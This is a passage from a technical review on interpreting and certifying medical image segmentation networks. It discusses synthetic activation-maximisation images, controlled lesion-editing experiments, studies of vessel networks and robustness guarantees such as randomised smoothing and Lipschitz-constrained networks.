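| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier method | 90.5% | 87.3% |

DeepInversion is another method that matches statistics of real activations, but it makes images only for classes. VITAL's lead is consistent but rests on few answers. The study covered nine internal neurons, and the percentages for them fit 126 answers per method, so VITAL would lead MACO by eight answers.

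Even the Fourier images reached 87% here, whereas similar images reached about 67% in the 2021 study. The questions were therefore probably much easier, and participants might have answered many of them correctly without any visualisation. The reported results do not include a condition without references, which would test this. They support the claim that VITAL's images are more helpful than older synthetic ones. Without a condition that used photographs, however, they do not show whether VITAL's images are more helpful than the photographs that activate a neuron most.

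Those photographs would pass the layer-by-layer check because they are real images, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that their theoretical argument also applies to photographs. Knowing the five highest responses does not determine the rest of the function. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always showing the images alongside real examples.

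### Other seeds and other settings

Stability is easier to test than faithfulness, because comparing repeated runs does not require knowing how the network treats real images. Few studies report this comparison, even for classifiers. Görgün and colleagues made three images per class from different seeds, but used them to calculate overall scores and did not report how similar the three were. Gustav and colleagues show several independently optimised images for each tissue type, but have not yet tested stability systematically.

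One channel may respond to several things, so the studies by Borowski and Zimmermann deliberately used sets of varied synthetic images. Görgün and colleagues found a ResNet50 channel that responds to both burritos and the bodies of dogs, and VITAL could make a separate image for each by first grouping the reference photographs. If one run produced only the burrito image and another only the dog image, the results would look unstable, although both would be right about the channel. A better test of stability is whether complete sets of images from different seeds lead readers to the same conclusion.

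Settings such as resolution can greatly change the result. With a ResNet50, enlarging MACO's images from 224 to 1,024 pixels across reduced the share of images that the network assigned to the intended class from 29.4% to 2.1%. With the Fourier method, the share fell from 21.3% to 3.4%. Yet Görgün and colleagues found the larger MACO images easier for people to read, so someone choosing the resolution by eye would have picked the version that the network recognised less often.

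People also often choose the number of steps by eye. For one set of illustrations, Geirhos and colleagues stopped some ascents after 6 steps and others after 512 because those images looked best, and they note that there is no principled way to choose. For the ascents they stopped early, longer runs gave similar but oversaturated images. Switching off the usual random shifts, rotations and changes of scale produced substantially different images.

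VITAL also depends on its reference images. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set, the share of synthetic images that CLIP recognised fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, but the ResNet50 still assigned 99.9% of the synthetic images to the intended class. A user who checked only the network's own label would not have noticed that the references were contaminated. A few mislabelled scans could have the same effect on visualisations of a tumour network.

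Most of this experience comes from everyday objects. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that varied the optimisation settings on three ImageNet classifiers, used common, easily recognisable classes such as bananas and bees. Anyone can see when a setting ruins a synthetic image of a banana, but if the texture of a synthetic glioma changes, even a radiologist may not be able to tell whether the change reflects the network or the setting.

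### What carries over to segmentation?

The theorem also applies to segmentation networks, since a pixel's logit, a sum over a region and a measure of how well the output matches a mask are all single numbers computed from an image. A CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 labels, while a photograph used to train a classifier has one, although neighbouring pixels in the slice mostly share the same label. The extra labels constrain the network's behaviour on real scans more tightly, but they add no constraint on images unlike any scan.

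The experimental results are less certain to carry over to segmentation networks. Segmentation could make the layer-by-layer check more precise, because masks show which grid cells belong to a tumour at each layer. Researchers could compare activations inside real and synthetic tumours and ignore the rest of the image, which would remove much of the problem with layout.

Researchers would also have to examine both routes through a U-Net, the coarse grid at the bottom and the skip connections. A synthetic input might resemble real tumours at the bottom but raise the tumour logit mainly through fine patterns carried by the skip connections, in which case the similarity would be misleading. To test for this, researchers could replace the skip connections' activations with those from a healthy scan and see whether the predicted tumour disappears.

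The largest practical difference is in what readers need to know. Borowski and colleagues found that lay people did as well as experts, but the experts were experts in neural networks, and everyone knew what the photographs showed. Tumour scans require medical knowledge, and even readers who have it can find the images hard to judge, as did the four pathologists in the study by Gustav and colleagues, only one of whom was board-certified.

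The same study gives limited support for using automatic similarity measures to reduce the need for experts. Gustav and colleagues compared the pathologists' labels for synthetic tissue with labels from several such measures. When the categories were distinct, some measures agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with one another. Others put almost everything into a few categories, and none could fully replace the experts.

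No study of a segmentation network seems to have compared synthetic inputs from different seeds or tested whether readers can use them to predict anything. The liver study used a single noise image for its cat-and-dog networks, Sandoval-Segura judged the images alone, and Natekar and colleagues left evaluation by radiologists to later work.

*Generalizing multistain immunohistochemistry tissue segmentation using one-shot color deconvolution deep neural networks* (2018), an earlier application to tissue slides, used activation maximisation on first-layer filters. Synthetic inputs are easiest to check in this layer because the filters' weights can be inspected directly. The results provide little evidence about deeper layers, where no such check is available.

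Reviews of the field can make the evidence sound stronger than it is. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) describes the liver study as evaluating the "robustness and sensitivity" of segmentation networks, which a reader could mistake for a test of stability. Gipiškis identified a lack of work on how explanation methods fail on segmentation networks, and this gap still appears to exist for synthetic inputs.

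The tests used on classifiers would need some adapting. A radiologist could see reference images for one channel of a brain-tumour network and choose which of two real scans activates it more. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, each made up of four kinds of MRI, one question would involve 72 pictures in addition to the two scans, so a smaller set would be more practical. The comparison should include a group that sees real scans as references and a group that sees none, because radiologists may be able to guess which scan a tumour network responds to without references.

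## How can a reading be checked on real scans and photographs?

In the liver study, the synthetic tumour quickly became about as round as real tumours, which suggests that the network relies on roundness. If it does, making lesions in real scans less round should weaken the network's response to them, even when their volume and average intensity stay the same.

### Stretching a lesion

No study seems to have run this test by editing real liver lesions, but the steps would be simple:

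1. Choose many lesions that the network outlines well, from scans that played no part in its training.
2. Stretch each lesion by a factor $s$ in one direction and shrink it by $\sqrt{s}$ in the other two, which preserves its volume.
3. Fill the space it leaves with liver tissue, using an inpainting program, which completes a missing part of an image from its surroundings.
4. Add a constant to the lesion's voxels to restore their mean intensity.
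5. Apply the same stretch to the doctor's outline.
6. Run the network, then measure Dice against the new outline and the difference between the tumour and background logits inside it.

With $s = 2$, a sphere 20 mm across becomes 40 mm long and 14 mm wide, and its sphericity falls from 1 to 0.86. The surface area used to calculate sphericity has to come from a smoothed mesh, as in *Self organisation of invasive breast cancer* (2024). Adding up the exposed voxel faces gives 1.5 times a sphere's true surface area, however small the voxels are, and so a sphericity of 0.67.

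The new outline matters because a network that outlined the stretched lesion perfectly would get a Dice of only 0.62 against the old one. Comparing the network's own masks before and after the edit doesn't solve this problem. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) makes this comparison for a brain-tumour network and treats it as a measure of stability, not accuracy.

### A control edit of the same size

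The network might react to traces of the editing instead of the new shape. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with models that answer questions about images. They erased each lesion by inpainting, then made a control image by using the same program to fill a region of the same shape elsewhere, leaving the lesion intact. A model that merely detects editing would answer "absent" equally often for both images.

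For roundness, the control should replace as much tissue as the stretch does without changing the shape. Shifting the sphere by 5.2 mm does this. Both edits move 38% of the lesion's volume outside its old outline, but the shifted lesion is still a sphere. The effect of shape on a measure $m$, averaged over $n$ lesions, is then

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(m_i^{\text{shifted}} - m_i^{\text{stretched}}\right).$$

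Suppose the mean Dice is 0.80 for the original lesions, 0.77 after the shift and 0.70 after the stretch. Editing then lowers the mean Dice by 0.03, and the change of shape lowers it by another 0.07.

Geometry could explain part of that 0.07. A stretched lesion has more surface for its volume, so the same boundary error lowers its Dice more. An outline about 1 mm too small all round has a Dice of 0.84 on the sphere and 0.82 on the stretched lesion. The mean logit has a similar bias, because more of the stretched lesion lies near its edge, where the network's predictions are less certain. Comparing voxels at the same depth below the surface would remove most of this bias.

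Stretching also makes the lesion narrower, and the network might respond to width. Round lesions 14 mm across would help to separate the two explanations. These are the main possible results:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The response falls steadily as $s$ rises, by more than after equal-sized shifts, and making irregular lesions rounder raises it | Supports reliance on roundness |
| Stretching and shifting have nearly the same small effect, with a narrow confidence interval | Refutes any sizeable reliance, for these lesions and this range of shapes |
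| Both edits sharply lower the response | Editing artefacts are too strong to draw a conclusion |
| Narrow round lesions do as badly as stretched ones | Width or size is a better explanation than roundness |

Researchers should decide in advance how large an effect would matter, and calculate the interval by patient, because lesions in the same liver are not independent. They should also brighten some lesions towards the intensity of the surrounding liver. If this lowers the logit difference by 3 and stretching lesions lowers it by 0.1, the test can detect a dependence, and the network depends only slightly on roundness.

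### What the editing adds

Moving voxels requires interpolation, which smooths the noise, and stretching a lesion also stretches its texture. *Towards Generalizable Tumor Synthesis* (2024) shows synthetic liver tumours with edges too sharp for a malignant tumour, noise that differs from the surrounding tissue, or an implausible sickle shape. Larger edits may be worse, since inpainting quality fell as lesion size grew in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026). This is another reason to match the control to the size of the edit.

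Specialists should check the edited scans without seeing the network's output, so that they can't favour edits that fit the hypothesis. They may reject many edits, as in the study by Gurram and colleagues, where specialists accepted 20 of 36 erasures. The researchers also filled a ring around intact lesions, starting two pixels from the edge, to test whether editing near a lesion was enough to change the answer. The same control would suit a segmentation network, because the outline it draws depends on the tissue just outside the lesion.

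A well-controlled result may not carry over to ordinary scans. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on edited images. It then reported only 9.6% of erased lesions as present, compared with 41% to 62% for nine commercial models. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than the model it was built from.

### What is already known about lesion shape

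The closest existing test inserted synthetic tumours instead of editing real ones. In *Label-Free Liver Tumor Segmentation*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) generated tumours from deformed ellipsoids, kept them away from blood vessels and blurred their edges. Two medical professionals then tried to tell real scans from synthetic ones. The one with six years' experience was right about only 26.5% of the scans they classified. The other, with 15 years' experience, got 71% right but was unsure about 19 of the 50 scans.

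The researchers then varied the tumours' shape, size, intensity, texture and location, and tested UNet++, nnU-Net and Swin UNETR, three segmentation networks trained on LiTS, the dataset used in the liver study. The networks were robust to changes in shape, texture and location but sensitive to changes in size and intensity. This is evidence that these networks do not rely strongly on roundness, though the liver study used a different network.

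Its strength depends on how much the shapes varied. The generator's standard ellipsoids have half-axes between 0.75 and 1.25 times a chosen radius, so their sphericity is at least 0.95 before deformation. If the tests stayed close to that range, they would miss a drop in response that begins at a sphericity of 0.86.

Comparing unedited lesions avoids editing artefacts. *Semantic-Aware Deformable Feature Alignment for Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) divides nodules into three equal groups by solidity, the area of a nodule divided by the area of the smallest convex shape around it. The most irregular nodules were the hardest to segment. But irregular edges are commonly associated with malignancy, so these nodules may differ in other ways that make them difficult. Solidity also doesn't measure elongation, since any ellipse has a solidity of 1. A test of roundness would need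 to group lesions by sphericity and match them on volume and intensity.

### Do vessel networks use the vessel tree?

Two studies of blood vessels examined a similar question about shape, one with attribution maps and the other with altered images. Garret, Vacavant and Frindel (2025), in *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?*, trained 3D U-Nets on liver vessels in CT and brain vessels in MRI. They chose points at branches, at vessel ends and midway between them, and computed the gradient of the network's output at each point with respect to the input.

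| Measurement | Liver vessels | Brain vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps analysed | 2,612 | 8,529 |
| Maps with a compact region of positive influence near the point | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Median distance from its centre to the point | 0.64 voxels | 0.20 voxels |
| Average influence inside the region, relative to outside | 109 times | 356 times |

Attribution strength correlated little with a vessel's thickness or the number of vessels connected to it. Garret and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mainly on local appearance and make little use of the vessel tree.

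The evidence for local influence is strong, but work on receptive fields has shown that some concentration around the target is normal in a convolutional network. The evidence that the network makes no use of connections between vessels is weaker, because a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the score at a voxel is the larger of $a$, its own brightness, and $b$, evidence from connected vessels. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$, the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero. But if the vessel fades until $a = 0.3$, $b$ keeps the score at 0.8. The researchers analysed only voxels that the network had correctly labelled as vessel, where local evidence may often have been sufficient. A more direct test would be to erase a connected vessel some distance from a faint one and compare the effect with that of erasing an equal amount of background.

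dos Santos Silva and Comin (2026), in *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation*, removed information from the images. They used 100 microscope images of mouse brain vessels and 40 photographs of the human retina, and ran three sets of experiments:

- To test texture and intensity, they trained a small classifier to tell vessel from background in microscope patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Shuffling the pixels reduced accuracy by 0.1%. Shuffling them and also giving every patch the same mean and spread of intensity reduced it by 7.1%, but it stayed above 75%.
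- To test shape, they trained segmentation networks on images that kept only the vessels' contours or centrelines. Dice was between 45% and 57%, compared with 90% for the full microscope images.
- To test context, they trained 160 U-Net variants with different receptive fields. The effective field levelled off at about 20 pixels. Training on separate patches of 32 by 32 pixels was enough for the best performance on microscope images, while performance on retinal photographs kept improving with larger patches.

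The texture result applies to the patch classifier, not to the segmentation networks. Shuffled and normalised patches still contain some intensity information, such as whether a few pixels are much brighter than the rest, and this might explain part of the remaining accuracy.

A larger limitation is that the researchers retrained the networks on the altered images. The low Dice scores show that these networks could not learn to segment vessels well from contours or centrelines alone, but not how much a network trained on full images uses shape along with other cues.

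*On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* (Mütze, Grabowsky et al., 2024) shows how much the choice of test images also matters. A network trained only on edge maps of street scenes had a mean IoU of 13% on ordinary photographs but 56% on photographs converted to edge maps. Edges therefore contain enough information to score well above 13%, and the low score came largely from testing on an unfamiliar kind of image. On ordinary photographs, a network trained on shape and colour reached 42%, one trained on texture and colour 20%, and one trained on all three 65%.

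### Trees, bicycles and snow

An object's surroundings can matter as much as its shape. In the earlier sky example, the heat map was strongest on a tree. Vinogradova and colleagues say only that the tree "may be highly informative" for predicting sky, and they show a single photograph. To find out whether the prediction depends on the tree, someone would have to replace the tree and check whether the sky's labels change.

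Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, build this kind of replacement into the method. They keep the object, cover its surroundings with a constant colour, and search for the smallest part of the surroundings that restores the network's original confidence:

$$M^* = \arg\min_M \; \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1 + \frac{\lVert R \odot \max(f_c(x) - f_c(x_M),\,0)\rVert_1}{\lVert R \rVert_1}.$$

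Here $R$ marks the object, $M$ marks the surroundings to keep, $x_M$ is the partly covered image and $f_c$ is the network's prediction for class $c$. The first term keeps $M$ small, and the second penalises any loss of confidence inside the object.

"Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation" tests its method on handwritten digits with textured backgrounds. In the training images, one digit always appeared with a particular texture in either the upper or the lower half. More than 90% of the grid saliency fell in the correct half, compared with about 50% for gradient maps, which is no better than guessing.

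On street scenes, bicycles accounted for 22% of the important surroundings when the network correctly labelled a rider, but only 10% when it mistook a rider for a pedestrian. In another photograph, a network labelled a cow on a road as a horse, but labelled it correctly once the researchers removed the surroundings. The second result is more direct evidence that a network depends on context, but it comes from one image, and a cow on a blank background is itself unusual.

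More recent work makes the altered images realistic. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, edited photographs while keeping the object's outline, then asked segmentation models for a misleading object by name. For example, they put a teddy bear in snow and asked for a polar bear. They kept only 4.4% of the 48,423 edited images they generated. SAM 3, a successor to Segment Anything that accepts text, wrongly found the named object in 7.9% of images with changed surroundings and 10.3% with a changed surface pattern. When the material changed but the shape remained, as with an aeroplane made of cloud, the error rate was 66.3%.

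That suggests SAM 3 relies heavily on shape. However, some of the misleading prompts were phrases such as "real airplane", and the word "real" may have had little effect on the model's output. Results also vary between models. YOLO-World accepted the misleading name in 70.5% of images with changed surroundings.

In medical scans, disease can itself be part of the context. *CF-Seg* (Mehta, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) edited signs of disease out of chest X-rays, which improved an unchanged network's outlines of the anatomy. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (Le, Tran and Le, 2026) replaced the mean and spread of each channel of a brain-tumour network's internal activations with values from other scans, then measured how much the predicted tumour changed. Larger changes helped to identify scans that the network segmented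 badly. But the mean and spread contain information about the tumour's grade as well as the hospital, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of context.

### What each kind of evidence can add

Attribution maps need testing too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reviews work showing that some maps barely change when researchers alter the network's weights, that some rank pixels about as well as chance, and that changes too small to see can alter a map. For segmentation, *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) points out that Grad-CAM can highlight regions that don't contribute to the prediction, and that the version by Vinogradova and colleagues has the same fault. Covering the highlighted pixels is an unreliable check because it can distort a medical image. For this reason, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability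 methods* (2025) does not treat such tests as a measure of faithfulness in its medical classifiers.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Edited real images | Whether changing a named feature changes the output | Features that nobody thought to edit |
| Retraining on altered images | How well a network can learn from one cue | Which cues an existing network uses |
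| Attribution map | Where a network may be sensitive in one image | Which property of that place matters |
| Synthetic input | A pattern that raises the response, even if nobody has named it | Whether the pattern matters in real images |

A synthetic input is most useful when it contains something unexpected. Radiologists would probably think to test whether a network responds to roundness, but they might never think to test a faint grid left by one hospital's scanner. If gradient ascent kept producing such a grid, researchers could add it to real scans from other hospitals, at the strength found in the first hospital's scans, and use a shuffled version of equal strength as a control. If false tumours increased only with the intact grid, this would show that the network's response to the pattern affects its output on real anatomy.

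## What robustness guarantees exist, and what do they cover?

A robustness guarantee covers every input in a stated set, whereas a test on edited scans covers only the edits that somebody made. Researchers have proved such guarantees for segmentation networks, but most concern whether small changes to a real image can change a pixel's label. Synthetic inputs usually lie far from any real image, so these guarantees rarely cover them.

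### Lower and upper bounds on a response

Gradient ascent guarantees only a lower bound on the highest possible logit. If the final image has a tumour logit of 10, the highest possible tumour logit is at least 10. The ascent does not show how much higher it could be, because it may have reached only a local maximum.

A toy network with a single pixel $x$, between 0 (black) and 1 (white), has two peaks:

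$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(4x - 2).$$

The response falls from 1 at black to 0 at mid-grey, then rises to 2 at white. Ascent from a pixel value of 0.3 darkens the pixel and stops at a response of 1, while ascent from 0.7 brightens it and stops at a response of 2. After both runs, the user knows that the maximum response is at least 2, but not whether it is higher.

Formal verification can supply the missing upper bound. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, sends a whole range of inputs through the network. When $x$ runs from 0 to 1, the first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2, so the response can't exceed 3. This bound is too high because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same pixel. The first term reaches its maximum only when the pixel is black, and the second only when it is white.

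The CROWN family of methods, which *TorchLean* (2026) describes, gets tighter results by passing linear upper and lower bounds through the network, which keeps track of how each term depends on the input. In the toy network, the first term is at most $1-x$ and the second is at most $2x$, so their sum is at most $1+x$, which is at most 2. Gradient ascent has already reached 2, so the maximum is exactly 2.

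In a larger network, the bounds rarely meet at the first attempt. The tool α,β-CROWN then splits the range of inputs and bounds each part separately. Splitting the toy range at 0.5 makes even the intervals exact, with a limit of 1 on the dark half and 2 on the bright half. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these parts at once. The tool won the annual competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition penalises errors heavily; it awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

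α,β-CROWN proves that some function $F(x)$ is positive for every $x$ in a box, meaning that each input value has its own lower and upper limit. With $F(x) = c - f(x)$, a proof establishes that the response never reaches $c$. In principle, then, someone who has made a synthetic input with a logit of 10 could find out whether any image reaches 12.

Verifiers are hard to apply to activation maximisation because they usually work on a tiny box around one image, whereas activation maximisation searches among all possible images. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that linear bounds loosen as the region grows, because more ReLUs can be either on or off within it. If the input to a ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, the straight line that bounds its output from above is too high by up to 0.5. If the range is −10 to 10,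 the line is too high by up to 5, and later layers can amplify the error.

Boxes also fit poorly when the limit applies to the total distance from an image rather than to each pixel. The corners of the smallest box around a ball in $n$ dimensions lie $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 512 times as far for a grey-scale slice of 512 by 512 pixels. Chiu and colleagues reduce this excess by tracking how each layer rotates and stretches the ball. On five small classifiers of digits and everyday objects, their method raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5%.

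### How large a segmentation network can verifiers handle?

Full proofs exist for small segmentation networks on small images. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) included two simplified U-Nets that separate cars from their background. The task was to prove that more than 1,314 pixels, or 90% of the image, stay correct when every input value can change by up to 1/255 or 3/255. The images therefore had about 1,460 pixels. The organisers picked them from images on which the networks already got about 99% of pixels right. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the verifier α,β-CROWN proved the property in 39 cases and found no counterexamples.

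A CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels is about 180 times as large as those images. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) note that even the leading competitions have used only simple segmentation networks with under a million parameters. The U-Nets in the study by Loos and colleagues had about 31 million. For larger networks and high-resolution images, Massena and colleagues write, formal methods either take too long or give bounds too loose to be useful.

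Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) likewise state in *NNV3*, a paper on a widely used verification tool, that high-dimensional segmentation "defeats exact verification". Their tool can now handle three-dimensional convolutions, which matters for whole scans, but they demonstrated this on a modest task, classifying four-frame clips of handwritten digits. They proved that the label was stable for changes of up to 3/255 in 7 of 10 cases, and the other three remained undecided. Verification of transformers is at a similar stage. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have two or three layers, and the task is to determine whether their label survives changes of 1/255.

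### A vote at each pixel

Randomised smoothing scales to ordinary segmentation networks by giving up certainty for a small, known error rate. It also replaces the network with a vote over noisy copies of the image. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted the method from classifiers. Their algorithm, SegCertify, works as follows:

1. Add random Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ to the image 10 times, run the network on each copy, and note the most common label at each pixel.
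2. Make 100 fresh noisy copies and count how many give each pixel the label noted in step 1.
3. At each pixel, test whether the label's true share of the vote exceeds a threshold $\tau$.
4. Tighten the tests to allow for the number of pixels.
5. Keep the labels that pass and abstain from labelling the other pixels.

The first two steps use separate copies because choosing the winner and measuring its lead on the same votes would exaggerate the lead. With high probability, none of the labels that pass can then change for any alteration of the image smaller than

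$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $R$ is the square root of the summed squared changes. The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates images that receive the label from those that do not. If 75% of the noisy copies fall on the right side of that boundary, the original image lies $0.67\sigma$ away from it. A smaller shift in any direction leaves the majority on the right side. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is about 0.17.

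Step 4 matters because an image has so many pixels. For a single pixel with an allowed error rate of 0.1%, 89 votes out of 100 are enough to show that the true share exceeds 75%. If the same test were applied to 262,144 pixels, up to 262 could pass by mistake on average. The simplest correction divides the error rate by the number of pixels, which keeps the chance of even one mistake in the whole map below 0.1%. Each pixel then needs 97 votes out of 100. Fischer and colleagues mainly use Holm's method, which starts equally strict and relaxes as more pixels pass.

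They tested 100 images each from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and Pascal Context, which has 59 classes of everyday things. These are the results at full resolution:

| Model | Cityscapes accuracy | Cityscapes mIoU | Pascal accuracy | Pascal mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 97% | 0.81 | 77% | 0.42 |
| Network trained on noisy images | 91% | 0.57 | 53% | 0.18 |
| Certified to 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 55% | 0.22 |
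| Certified to 0.34 | 34% | 0.06 | 17% | 0.03 |

Most of the accuracy loss on Cityscapes comes from training on noisy images, which the network needs in order to handle the noisy copies used for certification. Certification itself lowers accuracy only slightly at a radius of 0.17, where the model abstains on 11% of pixels, often ones it would have misclassified. Doubling the noise to reach a radius of 0.34 ruins the segmentation at full resolution. Shrinking the noisy images to half size before segmenting them averages out some of the noise and restores accuracy to 86%.

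The vote also takes time. A street scene needs about 93 seconds, compared with half a second for one pass of the network.

### How far does a radius of 0.17 reach?

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. Changing each by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image a distance of about 8.9, over 50 times the certified radius. A change that affects all the values equally stays within the radius only up to 0.0002 per value, or about a twentieth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. The certificate covers a visible change only if it is confined to very few pixels.

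A synthetic input that starts from noise is far outside the certified region. Even an ascent that starts from a real scan will usually leave the region within a few steps. Certifying a distance of 8.9 at the same threshold would require noise of strength 13, which would overwhelm an image whose values lie between 0 and 1.

A user can run SegCertify on the synthetic input itself. If the tumour label is certified, no alteration smaller than 0.17 will change it, so the label doesn't depend on an extremely delicate arrangement of pixels. The nearest real scan would still be far outside that range, so the certificate would not apply to how the network labels that scan.

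The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies of an image, but gradient ascent is normally run on the underlying network without noise. An image that produces a strong response in the network might therefore produce a weak one in the vote. Visualising the certified model would require averaging the gradient over noisy copies at every step. Kaur and colleagues found recognisable gradients in classifiers smoothed in this way, but they reported no comparable result for segmentation.

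### Coarser labels

Abstentions often occur because the vote is split between similar classes. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) gives such pixels a broader label. Suppose the network labels a pixel "car" in 55 of the 100 noisy copies, "truck" in 43 and "road" in 2. Neither "car" nor "truck" has enough votes to be certified, but together they have 98, which is enough to certify "vehicle".

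The algorithm has to choose a grouping for each pixel without using those votes, because picking one that they already support would bias the test. It first runs the network on a separate set of noisy copies and averages the class probabilities at each pixel. The smaller the gap between the top two classes, the broader the label it tests. It then makes fresh copies for the vote. On Cityscapes, the labels can widen from "bus" to "vehicle" and then to "dynamic obstacle".

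A method could obtain every certificate by using very broad labels, so Anani and colleagues introduced a score that gives broad labels less weight. On four photo datasets, their method scored higher than SegCertify and abstained less often.

Brain tumour labels already form a suitable hierarchy of enhancing part, core and whole tumour. A pixel whose label varies between enhancing and non-enhancing core could still get a certificate for "core". The method would not help at the outer edge, where the vote is between tumour and healthy tissue, because a label covering both would be useless to a surgeon.

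### Noise that follows the data

Gaussian noise changes an image equally in every direction, although real images differ from one another mostly in a few directions. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) therefore add noise only along the directions in which similar images vary, in proportion to that variation. They work out these directions separately for each image, using the 500 images in the data most similar to it.

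The certified region is then an ellipsoid instead of a ball. If similar images have a standard deviation of 5 along one direction and 0.1 along another, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0.75 gives a region that extends 1.7 along the first and 0.03 along the second. The region has zero extent in directions where the similar images do not vary.

Niazi and colleagues tested a network that segments faces into parts such as eyes, lips and hair, using 100 test images. The table gives certified mIoU and the share of pixels on which the vote abstained:

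| Noise setting $\sigma$ | mIoU, ordinary noise | mIoU, shaped noise | Abstained, ordinary noise | Abstained, shaped noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 74.0% | 74.6% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.10 | 60.8% | 73.4% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 57.4% | 40.1% | 13.8% |
| 1.00 | 2.1% | 35.6% | 8.8% | 30.6% |

The table exaggerates the advantage because, as the researchers point out, the two methods do not make equally large changes at the same $\sigma$. Their comparisons with noise of equal size suggest that restricting the directions is an important part of the improvement.

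In the last row, ordinary noise leads to few abstentions but almost no correct segmentation. The network predicts the same few labels whatever the image contains, and these are easy to certify because they never change. A certificate guarantees that a label stays constant even if it is wrong, so the all-background network described earlier would be certified at any radius.

A guarantee based on shaped noise is closer to what a radiologist might want, such as an unchanged diagnosis when a lesion is slightly larger or smaller. But it doesn't protect against an attacker, who can choose a change outside the ellipsoid. The guarantee also assumes that the noise keeps the shape computed for the original image. If a user recomputed the shape from a nearby image's own 500 neighbours, the vote would use different noise and the original certificate would not apply.

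The method needs images that line up, such as cropped and centred faces, so that pixel-by-pixel distance is meaningful. Scans of livers in different positions would probably have to be aligned first, and 500 similar scans might be hard to find.

### A speed limit inside the network

Massena and colleagues build the limit $L$ discussed earlier, on how fast the response can change, into the network itself by constraining the weights of every layer. The logits then provide a certificate directly, without noise or voting. At a correctly labelled pixel whose two highest logits are $g_1$ and $g_2$, the label can't change for any alteration smaller than

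$$R = \frac{g_1 - g_2}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With $L = 1$ and logits of 3 and 1, the radius is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The smallest change that closes the gap of 2 lowers the larger logit by 1 and raises the smaller by 1, a change of Euclidean length $\sqrt{2}$.

For a whole map, the attacker has to divide one budget among all the pixels. Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.05, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.30, and the budget is 0.10. Any of the first three could change on its own. For several pixels to change together, their squared radii must add up to no more than the squared budget, 0.01. The first two use 0.0089, which leaves too little for a third. At most two labels can therefore change, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 50%.

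On Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the method compares with SegCertify as follows, with abstentions counted as errors:

| Size of change covered | Speed-limited network | SegCertify |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 81.8% in about 0.1 seconds | 83.1% in 62 seconds |
| 0.17 | 77.3% in about 0.1 seconds | 84.8% in 63 seconds |

The Lipschitz-constrained network comes close to SegCertify's results at the smaller perturbation distance and is about 600 times faster. Its guarantee is deterministic, whereas SegCertify's has a 0.1% chance of error.

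The guarantees are weaker for a medical task. Massena and colleagues trained a network to outline polyps in images from inside the bowel, then calculated an upper limit on the share of polyp pixels it could miss under attack. The limit was 61% for changes of up to 0.1 and 87% for changes of up to 0.3. Pixel accuracy on street scenes hides this kind of weakness, because large areas of road and building are easy to certify.

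A built-in limit also gives an upper bound on activation maximisation. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, no 512 by 512 image is more than 256 away from a uniform mid-grey slice in Euclidean distance. With $L = 1$, no such image can therefore have a tumour logit more than 256 above that of the grey slice. For a pixel with a receptive field 100 pixels across, the bound falls to 50. These bounds hold for every image in that range, but if gradient ascent finds a logit of 10, they don't rule out a much higher maximum.

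### Guarantees for random changes

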